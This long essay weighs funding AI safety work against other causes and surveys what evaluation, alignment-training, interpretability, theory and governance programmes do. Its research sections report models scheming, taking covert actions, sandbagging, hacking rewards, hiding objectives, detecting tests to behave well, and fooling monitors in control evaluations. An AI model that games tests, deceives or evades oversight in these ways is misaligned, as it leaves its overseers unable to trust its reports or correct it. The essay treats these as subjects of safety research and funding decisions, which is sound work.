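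The fourth approach is to improve values and institutions. The world might eventually settle into either liberal democracies or totalitarian surveillance states, and work done now might influence which. However, people have been pushing society in hundreds of competing directions for thousands of years, and there is no obvious mechanism that would make an improvement last. Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about this work, partly because any estimate of its value would depend on highly subjective probabilities.

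These doubts weaken the case for the alternatives to AI work, but one of them also applies to AI work. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that we should perhaps start fairly confident that any one choice has a tiny effect on humanity's long-run prospects, and change our minds only slightly in response to shaky estimates. Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is such an estimate. We can be more confident that extinction is permanent than that a political reform will last, but that doesn't make us more confident that the money would prevent extinction.

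### If AI arrives soon

Some broad work takes a long time to have an effect. Suppose a programme to improve science lessons for 12-year-olds would produce its first researchers after 15 years. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in each five-year period, if it hasn't already, should think there is only a one-in-eight chance that it won't have arrived by then. She should therefore discount the programme's expected contribution to preparing for AI by about seven-eighths, though the children would still get a better education.

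Short timelines matter even more for patient philanthropy. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $100 grows to $128 in five years and about $13,000 in a hundred. Suppose a dollar does the same amount of good whenever it is spent before transformative AI arrives, and none afterwards. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if the chance that AI arrives during that year is below about 4.8%. An even chance of AI within 20 years works out at 3.4% a year, so a donor who expects that should wait. An even chance within ten years works out at 6.7% a year, and within five years at 13%, so donors with those expectations should give now.

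The second assumption could easily be wrong. MacAskill suggests that once AI systems can do good research on humanity's long-run priorities, philanthropists could buy large amounts of this research just before AI surpasses people in general, while the results could still influence important decisions. If that work were much cheaper and better than human research, a donor might do well to save some money for it. She would be saving for a few years at most, though, and would need to be ready to spend quickly.

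Work on problems other than AI is still worthwhile if timelines are short. Some people think it is pointless because they expect aligned AI to cure malaria and end factory farming, and misaligned AI to kill the people and animals that charities are trying to help. But the Congolese bednets will go out between 2027 and 2029, and many of the children they protect would otherwise die before any AI could save them. A 10% chance that AI later kills everyone reduces the value of saving a child by at most a tenth.

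Aligned AI may also take longer to solve these problems than its enthusiasts expect. It might invent a cheap way to grow meat without animals, but people would still have to build the factories, get them approved and persuade consumers to eat the product. Meat companies would have AI too, and if it does what its owners want, it might make factory farming more profitable. Campaigns to change laws and attitudes could therefore matter more after such an invention than before it.

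People have been wrong about technological turning points before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government controlling all the major weapons. Nuclear weapons transformed war, but conventional armies and diplomacy still mattered. If AI also changes the world in many stages, a health programme planned today could be useful for decades. If the future is too unpredictable to plan a health programme, it is probably also too unpredictable to plan much AI policy.

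These replies show that work on other causes can keep most of its value, but not that it does more good than AI work. Bednets could be as useful as ever and still be the worse use of the money. Short timelines are a strong reason against slow, broad work as a way of preparing for AI, but a much weaker reason against helping people who would benefit soon.

### A safer future or a better one

Targeted work on AI also needs a specific goal. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) distinguishes *surviving*, avoiding extinction or another near-total loss of value this century, from *flourishing*, how good we should expect the future to be if we do survive. In his example, the chance of survival is 80%, and a future in which we survive achieves 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making every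 surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as making survival certain.

The 10% figure depends on what counts as the best feasible future. MacAskill accepts that a surviving world might be wonderful compared with ours and still achieve a small fraction of what was possible. People who would be satisfied with a happy and peaceful Earth might rate the same world at 90%, and for them survival is the bigger problem. The two targets also overlap, because a world permanently stuck at 10% has lost most of its potential value and so has suffered an existential catastrophe under the usual definition.

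MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell also argue that a world rescued from catastrophe may be worth less than the average world. They imagine that we are equally likely to live in a well-run world or a badly run one. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible future if it survived. The badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. A donor who doesn't know which world she lives in would expect a surviving world to achieve 10%. But if her grant prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that she lives in the badly run world, and she should expect only 1.9%. Preventing a catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what she would have estimated using the 10% figure. The effect would be much weaker if AI catastrophes were also common in well-run worlds, for instance because alignment is very hard for everyone.

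MacAskill claims only that improving the futures in which we survive is roughly as important as ensuring survival. He and Trammell guess that work on improving those futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but they think it is probably harder to make progress on. Evidence of danger might persuade people to pay for safety, since most don't want to die. Few want to pay for distant galaxies to be used wisely, and some would oppose reforms that reduce their power.

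A donor who adopted MacAskill's target would still fund work on AI but would choose somewhat different projects. MacAskill would rather the first superintelligent system came from a group of countries, or from a single country where power is spread among many companies and institutions, because he thinks this would make an entrenched dictatorship less likely. Putting all development into one closely guarded project could make accidents less likely but a dictatorship more likely. Donors who care only about preventing AI takeover might support such a project, while those who also care about flourishing have a strong reason to oppose it.

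Digital minds would also get more attention. MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, since digital beings could reproduce much faster than humans and live in many more places. If people decide soon whether such beings can own property, vote or refuse work, and the decision lasts, it could affect almost everybody who ever lives. Companies that profit from owning AI systems might train them not to ask for rights. But giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it easier for them to escape human control, so researchers need to study AI rights and human control together.

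Within alignment research, MacAskill's view gives more importance to AI systems' values. Some researchers want to make AI *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction from people. That protects us if the AI's values are bad, but it also lets a cruel owner use the AI for cruel purposes. An AI with good values of its own could give a president honest advice, and might treat us better if it ever took control. However, an AI with firm moral convictions might resist attempts to change them, and MacAskill accepts that there may be a trade-off between good values and corrigibility. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is easier to support on both views, because a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe.

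## What the programmes do from day to day

The argument's fourth premise is that identifiable programmes reduce the risk from AI and that their expected effect is good. Funders in this field pay people to test what AI models can do, train models to behave well, study models' internals, develop a theory of alignment, draft rules, and recruit more people for this work. Ten years ago, a donor would have found it much harder to say what her money would fund.

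### From a cleaning robot to lists of projects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, describes five kinds of accident that a hypothetical office-cleaning robot might cause.

- *Negative side effects*: it knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- *Reward hacking*: it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
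- *Scalable oversight*: its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback what to throw away.
- *Safe exploration*: it experiments with new ways of mopping, and one of them involves a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested experiments for each problem, many of them in small simulated worlds. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) set out four directions in draft: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the feedback that people give AI systems, understanding the inside of neural networks, and making AI truthful and honest. Applicants had to describe the steps of their project, the result they hoped for, and how that result would make AI systems less likely to take power from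 people. Open Philanthropy wanted most of the proposal to cover the steps and the result, but warned that it would critically examine the explanation of how the project would reduce the risk.

By the time of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the four directions had become 21 research areas. One of these is *control evaluations*, in which researchers test whether AI systems could get past the people and programs monitoring them if they tried. Open Philanthropy said the list leaned towards subjects its staff already knew and was not an objective ranking. It also set a high bar for new ways of aligning superintelligence and for conceptual work on the risks, although it was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on systems much more capable than people.

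The research questions have narrowed over time, as reward hacking shows. In 2016 it was illustrated by a robot hiding a mess, and in 2021 it was one example of a risk to measure. In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked under what conditions AI systems trick human raters into giving them scores they don't deserve, and how serious the problem is in practice. In its 2026 call, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked two questions that a graduate student could start on now. The first is whether researchers can use early signs to predict reward hacking before it becomes severe. The second is whether the tricks a model learns for fooling its monitors carry over to other tasks.

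The same company proposes an experiment on hacking. Researchers would train a model further on skills that may mainly help defenders, such as detecting attacks and securing systems, then measure how much it had improved at defence and at attack. If defence improved more, they would still have to check that the model wasn't hiding what it had learned about attacking.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, looks for people to found organisations. Its staff compare AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors and deposit insurance. Each idea on the project's list, *Build something important*, has a grantmaker who wants to fund it, though other people may already be working on the same problem. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the funder tells founders that they will need a convincing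 *theory of change*, the steps by which their work is supposed to reduce the risk. It adds that they will spend years working towards the absence of a catastrophe, which is nearly impossible to measure.

### Evaluations

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, so that a dangerous ability doesn't surprise the developer or a government. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, tests whether models can do long tasks on their own.

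METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine for testing a model. Staff first connect the model to a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and manages its work. They try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take a day, but the software often breaks and some of the tasks are faulty. Finally, automatic searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people read them and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

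The measurement itself comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, from picking out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds for a person) to making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster (eight hours). Skilled professionals made over 800 attempts at the tasks, which took them 2,529 hours. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

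p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. So h, the model's *time horizon*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β describes how sharply its chances fall as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than its horizon for 50%. If the ratio is five, a model with a five-hour horizon should have an 80% chance on a one-hour task and, because the curve is symmetrical, a 20% chance on a 25-hour task.

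A model with a 50% chance of success across a set of tasks can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period, and horizons have probably doubled faster since. But the horizons of good models are now hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.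 METR came to regard any measurement above 16 hours with that set of tasks as unreliable.

It is also unclear how much the tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people METR timed had never seen the projects. When METR timed some repairs to its own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work by someone who knew the project.

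In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that METR's measurement provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that models handle much shorter pieces of real work than the trend suggests, and that the gap is growing. I find Naam's narrower criticism more convincing than Witkin's. METR's test does show that successive models have improved enormously at well-defined software tasks, even if it exaggerates what they could do in an office.

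A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

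METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues look at abilities that could speed up AI research. One task was to design a new evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, and training has improved models fastest where a computer can check the answer.

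The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests a more specific danger, that a model could take over a company's computer network. It built a simulated network and a 32-step attack that ends with the attacker in full control. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Nobody was defending the network, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how they would do against a company with a competent security team.

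### Alignment training

Tests can reveal that a model misbehaves, but someone then has to change the model. A model that hides what it is doing is especially worrying, because its developers might not find out in time to correct it.

Some researchers write down the rules they want a model to follow and build situations that might lead it to break them. They train the model, put it in new situations, and read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Then they revise the rules or the training and start again. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, followed this process in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They gave OpenAI's models written principles against *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained the models to reason about those principles before acting.

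They then tested the models on 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations, chosen to be unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in a smaller model, o4-mini. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates don't measure how often the models deceived ordinary users.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody was probably testing them. When the researchers made a model more aware of this, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models getting better at recognising tests. The researchers said they could not rule this out, and they still found some misbehaviour when they looked harder for it. Their method also depends on reading the model's reasoning, which will get harder if models stop reasoning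 in ordinary English.

AI systems may take over part of this work. A study from August 2026 compared 28 human researchers with AI agents that devise and test remedies by themselves. The agents mitigated ten alignment failures. Such a comparison requires failures that someone has already identified and knows how to score, so it can't show whether the agents would notice a failure that nobody had described to them. METR's poor opinion of the evaluations that models designed is a reason to doubt that they would, at least for now.

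### Interpretability

A model might have a bad reason for behaving well in every test. *Interpretability* researchers hope to find the reason by examining the model's internal workings. They record the numbers the model computes as it runs, then look for patterns that match something a person would recognise, such as a topic or an intention. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents each set of numbers as a combination of a few patterns. Researchers label the patterns, then check each label by strengthening or suppressing its pattern and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

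Anthropic tested how useful this is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers secretly gave a model the bad objective of exploiting quirks in *reward models*, programs that developers often use in place of people to score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model a list of supposed quirks and trained it to exploit some of them, and it began to exploit others on the list as well. For example, it had been taught that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, so it put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong.

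Four teams who knew nothing about the objective had up to three days to investigate the model. Three of them found the objective. They examined the model's internals with sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing answers, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed to the teams' success. The successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the quirks the model was exploiting. An objective that developed by accident would probably leave no such documents. The teams had also been told to look for something, and there was one thing to find. An investigator who found nothing in an ordinary model after three days wouldn't know whether there was nothing to find or they had missed it.

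Open Philanthropy was similarly cautious about interpretability in its 2025 call. It said real-world uses had been limited, and researchers had found few cases in which looking inside a model worked better than studying its behaviour. It therefore prioritised practical uses and wanted standard tasks for comparing methods.

### Alignment theory

If an AI system becomes better than people at a job, people may no longer be able to tell whether it has done the job honestly. Much of alignment theory is a search for ways to supervise such a system that would work even if it were trying to deceive its supervisors. The daily work resembles mathematics. A researcher defines simplified versions of the AI system and the person checking it, states what a good method of supervision would guarantee, and tries to prove the guarantee or find a counterexample.

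The British government's Alignment Project funds this kind of research as well as experimental work. According to the AI Security Institute, which runs it, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their theories of change and budgets, and funded 60. The funded projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. An economist might ask how to reward honest reports from someone who knows more than you do, and a cognitive scientist might ask what kinds of argument mislead human judges.

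One well-developed proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested it in 2018. Suppose the question is the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. The two systems give different results, so she asks each for the calculation's value at the halfway point. If they agree on that value, their disagreement begins in the second half, and otherwise it begins in the first. She then asks about the middle of that half. After about 20 such questions, only one disputed step is left, and she can check it herself, so a system that lied about the result would lose.

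In the original version, the honest system might have to do an impossible amount of work to answer a dishonest opponent. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, under new rules, the honest system can win with computation that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. For a problem of size 60, polynomial growth might mean 60³, or 216,000 steps, while exponential growth might mean 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion.

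The proof is about an idealised debate. It assumes the judge is right about the step she checks, and it doesn't show that training would produce a system that argues honestly. It also applies to questions that divide into small steps, and many important questions, such as whether to sign a treaty, don't. In experiments with human debaters, researchers at OpenAI had found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so tangled that an honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't locate the mistake.

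Irving's new organisation, Resolution, would count either making progress on alignment or finding out why it is hard as a success. This makes sense for theorists, since a proof that a method cannot work could save others years of work on it. A funder would still need someone to act on negative results.

### Governance

A company may release a model it knows is dangerous because it fears that a competitor will release one first. Governance work tries to change what companies have to do, or at least what they have to disclose. Open Philanthropy divided this work into six areas in 2025: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis of possible threats. The people it funds might spend a day turning a vague duty to test models into a standard that an engineer could follow, comparing drafts of a bill, or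 explaining to a legislator's staff what an evaluation can detect. Coefficient Giving declines AI governance proposals that are unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, surveyed opinion on such duties in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). They asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies working towards human-level AI might adopt. Several practices, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous abilities, each had the support of 98% of respondents. The survey couldn't show that audits prevent disasters.

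Illinois took up the idea in its 2026 law on AI audits. An audit requirement only helps if someone writes the standard, enough people are able to apply it, and the company gives auditors the access they need. Anthropic's exercise with the hidden objective suggests that access matters a great deal, since auditors who could only converse with a model would be in the same position as the team that failed.

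A funder also can't simply count such a law as one of its results. The survey appeared three years earlier, but that doesn't show that anybody in Illinois read it, and companies, campaigners and constituents also try to influence legislators. Coefficient Giving's account of its recent work on AI doesn't mention the law, so it provides no evidence that any group it funds influenced the bill. Better evidence might be a clause that first appeared in a grantee's draft, or a statement by the bill's sponsor that it would have failed without a grantee's help. Even then, the law would make people safer only if it changed what companies do.

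The same uncertainty applies to most attempts to influence policy, including many that worked. They can still be a good use of money, but a donor has to judge them mainly on whether the proposed rules are sensible and the people promoting them are competent.

### Training and recruiting people

Every other programme needs staff, but Coefficient Giving believes there are more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists what Open Philanthropy has paid for: training and mentorship, events, groups, and resources such as blog posts, podcasts and videos. Open Philanthropy also wants to attract people from outside computer science. From day to day, staff mostly read applications, match participants with mentors, organise seminars, and help people find jobs afterwards.

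One of these programmes, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), supported early research on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The researchers showed that leading models could, when instructed, answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and other questions normally. OpenAI and Apollo later tried to train sandbagging and other covert behaviours out of models.

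Catalyze Impact, which helps people found AI safety organisations, introduced a cohort of 11 organisations. One of them, Luthien, is turning research on AI control into working products. Another, Anchor Research, develops tests of whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. A third, AI Leadership Collective, trains employees of the leading AI companies to start safety projects where they work. The number of new organisations is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether they will last or produce anything useful.

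A programme's effect is also hard to measure. Suppose 30 of the 40 people on a fellowship go on to jobs in AI safety. If 24 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship added only six people, and the cost per person added is five times what it first appeared. Some of those six may have taken posts that would have gone to almost equally good candidates. Others may later use what they learned to make AI more capable. Organisers could learn more by comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but classes are usually small, and people who miss one fellowship often get another.

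The value of recruitment depends on the work recruits go on to do. If interpretability turned out to be useless, training 100 more interpretability researchers would be useless too, unless they moved on to something better.

### How experts rank the research

A donor could reasonably ask researchers which work is most promising. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew, but only 53 did.

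The respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed with two statements. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The *tractability* statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings. The areas below are some of the closest to the technical programmes.

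| Programme | Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Evaluations | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Alignment training | Training against inputs that provoke bad behaviour | 3.80 | 3.60 | 42 |
| Alignment training | Using AI systems to give feedback during training | 3.10 | 2.80 | 69 |
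| Interpretability | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 |
| Interpretability | Mapping individual patterns and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |
| Alignment theory | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
| Alignment theory | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 53 |

Practical testing scored highest overall, and the mathematics of how neural networks learn scored lowest. The top individual area was forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow, with a score of 21.25. But only three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to about 19.1, putting it in joint fourth place, so the order of the top few areas means very little. The broader preference for testing is more credible because it recurs across many areas, some of which had about 15 ratings.

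The tractability question also favoured testing, because a new evaluation can be ready within two years and a theory of how neural networks generalise probably can't. Respondents thought some security work, such as controlling who can access models, was very important but unlikely to make much progress with $10 million. A funder with more money and patience might rank the areas differently. So might one who cares mainly about existential catastrophe, since an area could score 5 for importance by preventing accidents that kill a few hundred people.

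O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written notable papers in the areas on the list, and encouraged them to rate subjects they knew. These people understand the work, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on it. Even so, they sometimes disagreed sharply. The second-largest disagreement in the survey was over mapping individual patterns and circuits, which many people consider the core of interpretability.

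Later events have supported some of the respondents' judgements. They completed the survey by March 2025 and ranked every area concerned with interactions between AI agents in the top 30, more than a year before hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. However, O'Brien and colleagues could not score tests of whether AI can automate AI research because too few people rated that area, and by November 2026 METR was devoting a major report to it.

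The survey left out governance and recruitment, and it had no separate question about whether research might do harm. One respondent still raised this concern about the top-ranked area. Research that predicts which abilities will appear as models grow could help a regulator prepare for them, but it could also help a company build them sooner.

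## How daily research connects to the stakes

A donor who accepts that AI threatens an enormous future still has to choose between a team that tests models, a laboratory that studies their internals and a group that drafts legislation. The size of the future doesn't help her choose; she has to know how much each programme changes the risk. Suppose the testers would lower the chance of catastrophe by two in a million, and the drafters by one in a million. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the testers save 200 million lives in expectation and the drafters save 100 million. With 10²⁴ at stake, both numbers are ten billion times larger, but the testers still save only twice as many lives as the drafters.

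### General and specific arguments

The EA Forum post *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* sorts the arguments for working on AI by how much they assume about what goes wrong. A very general argument is that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century and that, if it does, influencing it is probably one of our best chances to improve the long-term future. A very specific argument is that one scenario, described in detail, is plausible and would mean losing most of the future's value. Carlsmith's argument falls in between, because he specifies that AI agents seek power but not how they get it.

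General arguments are easier to accept because they require fewer things to be true. The post's author thinks the strongest current case for working on AI is fairly general, and that disagreement about which scenarios are plausible weakens only the more specific arguments. But a general argument gives little guidance on what to do. One commenter compared it to knowing only that human activity has disrupted the climate. Someone who also knows that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth can try to cut emissions, remove the gases or cool the planet in some other way.

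The comments also describe a mistake a funder could make. Alice, an AI safety researcher, persuades Bob that AI will have a huge effect on the world. Bob concludes that AI mustn't discriminate against people of colour or make wars more devastating. Alice agrees, then tells him to work on training AI with human feedback. Bob has accepted a reason for one kind of work and ended up doing another. A foundation that mainly fears a permanent dictatorship would make the same mistake if it funded only research on making AI obey its owner.

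The scenario also affects which methods look useful. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* observes that early arguments, especially in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities. If that assumption is right, nobody can solve alignment by trial and error, and experiments on weaker models are much less useful. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from each generation's failures. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) counts at least six arguments for making AI safety a priority, and a person can accept any one without the others. Donors who all say they support AI safety may therefore want quite different research.

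### Few goals that funders could trust

Most programmes aim at an intermediate goal, such as a new law or slower AI development, that is meant to make a catastrophe less likely. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote that it was hard to know which of these goals would help. He said he had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with other experienced people in the field, and that they agreed on very little. They disagreed about which goals did more good than harm, and even about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier.

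Muehlhauser listed three bottlenecks. He estimated that only a few thousand people shared the longtermist outlook, and very few of them had the skills for AI governance. He could fund people outside this group, and mostly did, but he didn't know which goals were good, so he couldn't tell which of their projects would help. He could also fund research into which goals were good, but it was hard to define that research so that people without a longtermist outlook could do it.

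He still funded research on how AI might develop, scholarships and career advice, and support for people who might later have influence. He also funded work on the few goals he had come to trust, such as particular lines of alignment research. He meant much of this spending to make good decisions possible later. He similarly suggested that individuals build credibility in government or at AI companies before a "crunch time" of important decisions. He guessed that if a crunch time came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between two and 15 years.

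That is reasonable when nobody knows which policy is right, but it works less well if the crunch time has already begun. Muehlhauser's account is also five years old. By 2025, Open Philanthropy could list six governance areas it wanted to fund, so it had evidently found more to do, but this does not show that the experts had come any closer to agreement.

### Results that don't hold for later models

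In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because subtracting the pattern only partly solved the problem.

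Tests that worked on earlier models stopped working within a few generations. A system capable of taking over would differ from today's models far more than Sonnet 4.5 differed from its predecessors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* calls experience with less capable models "helpful but insufficient", because many details will be different.

Nanda reasonably replies that if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's language models, and people who keep studying the best current systems will be able to adapt as those systems change. Anthropic's researchers adapted in time for the audit before the model's release. Nanda also points out that anyone who expects dangerous AI to be wildly different should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety work, not just interpretability. His reply is more convincing about how future systems will be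 designed than about how capable they will be, because a later model with the same design might hide its awareness of a test in ways that Sonnet 4.5 couldn't.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

A model can also do better on a safety test just because it is cleverer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this happens. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as a measure of general ability.

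They then compared each model's rank on general ability with its rank on safety tests, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if the first and second of five models swap places, and so do the third and fourth, the correlation is 80%.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
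|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite attempts to trick it | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
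| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, so ETHICS tracks general ability about as closely as one maths exam tracks another. About half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with general ability. A company could raise its score on one of these tests by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. They add that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive to describe ordinary AI research as safety work.

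A property can matter even if it correlates highly with general ability. People need AI systems to tell the truth, but if larger models will do so anyway, a donor who funds work on truthfulness may achieve little that wouldn't have happened without her. A correlation across models also doesn't show that a safety technique has failed. Researchers can test the technique by applying it to one model and comparing that model with an unmodified copy. Ren and colleagues accept that this would help, but say researchers have often abandoned such controls once a test became popular. They want every new safety test's correlation with general ability to be reported. A low correlation wouldn't prove that the test was good, and the correlations in the table may have changed since 2024.

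### Problems that are convenient to study

The most useful problem to work on depends on what everyone else is doing, and researchers often can't tell which problem that is. UK AISI thinks researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others. Such problems are probably also easier to publish on, since a clear gain on an accepted measure makes a good paper.

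Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that reproduce a model's internal numbers from a small set of patterns. The reproductions became more accurate, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. The team learned much more by testing the tools on practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from the patterns would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The tools were still good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden objective, but the team gave them a lower priority.

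The best defence of working on convenient problems is that nobody can foresee which research will matter. A commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Nanda agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but he thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. A funder can still reasonably pay for such work as a bet on a talented person. She shouldn't require that person to invent a detailed story about how the research will prevent a catastrophe, because she would learn nothing from it.

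### Findings that change nobody's decision

If Anthropic would have released Sonnet 4.5 whether the misbehaviour rate was 0% or 8%, the corrected measurement didn't affect its decision to release the model. Researchers outside the companies also often don't know what findings would change a company's decisions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) listed no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, only the personal views of one of its researchers.

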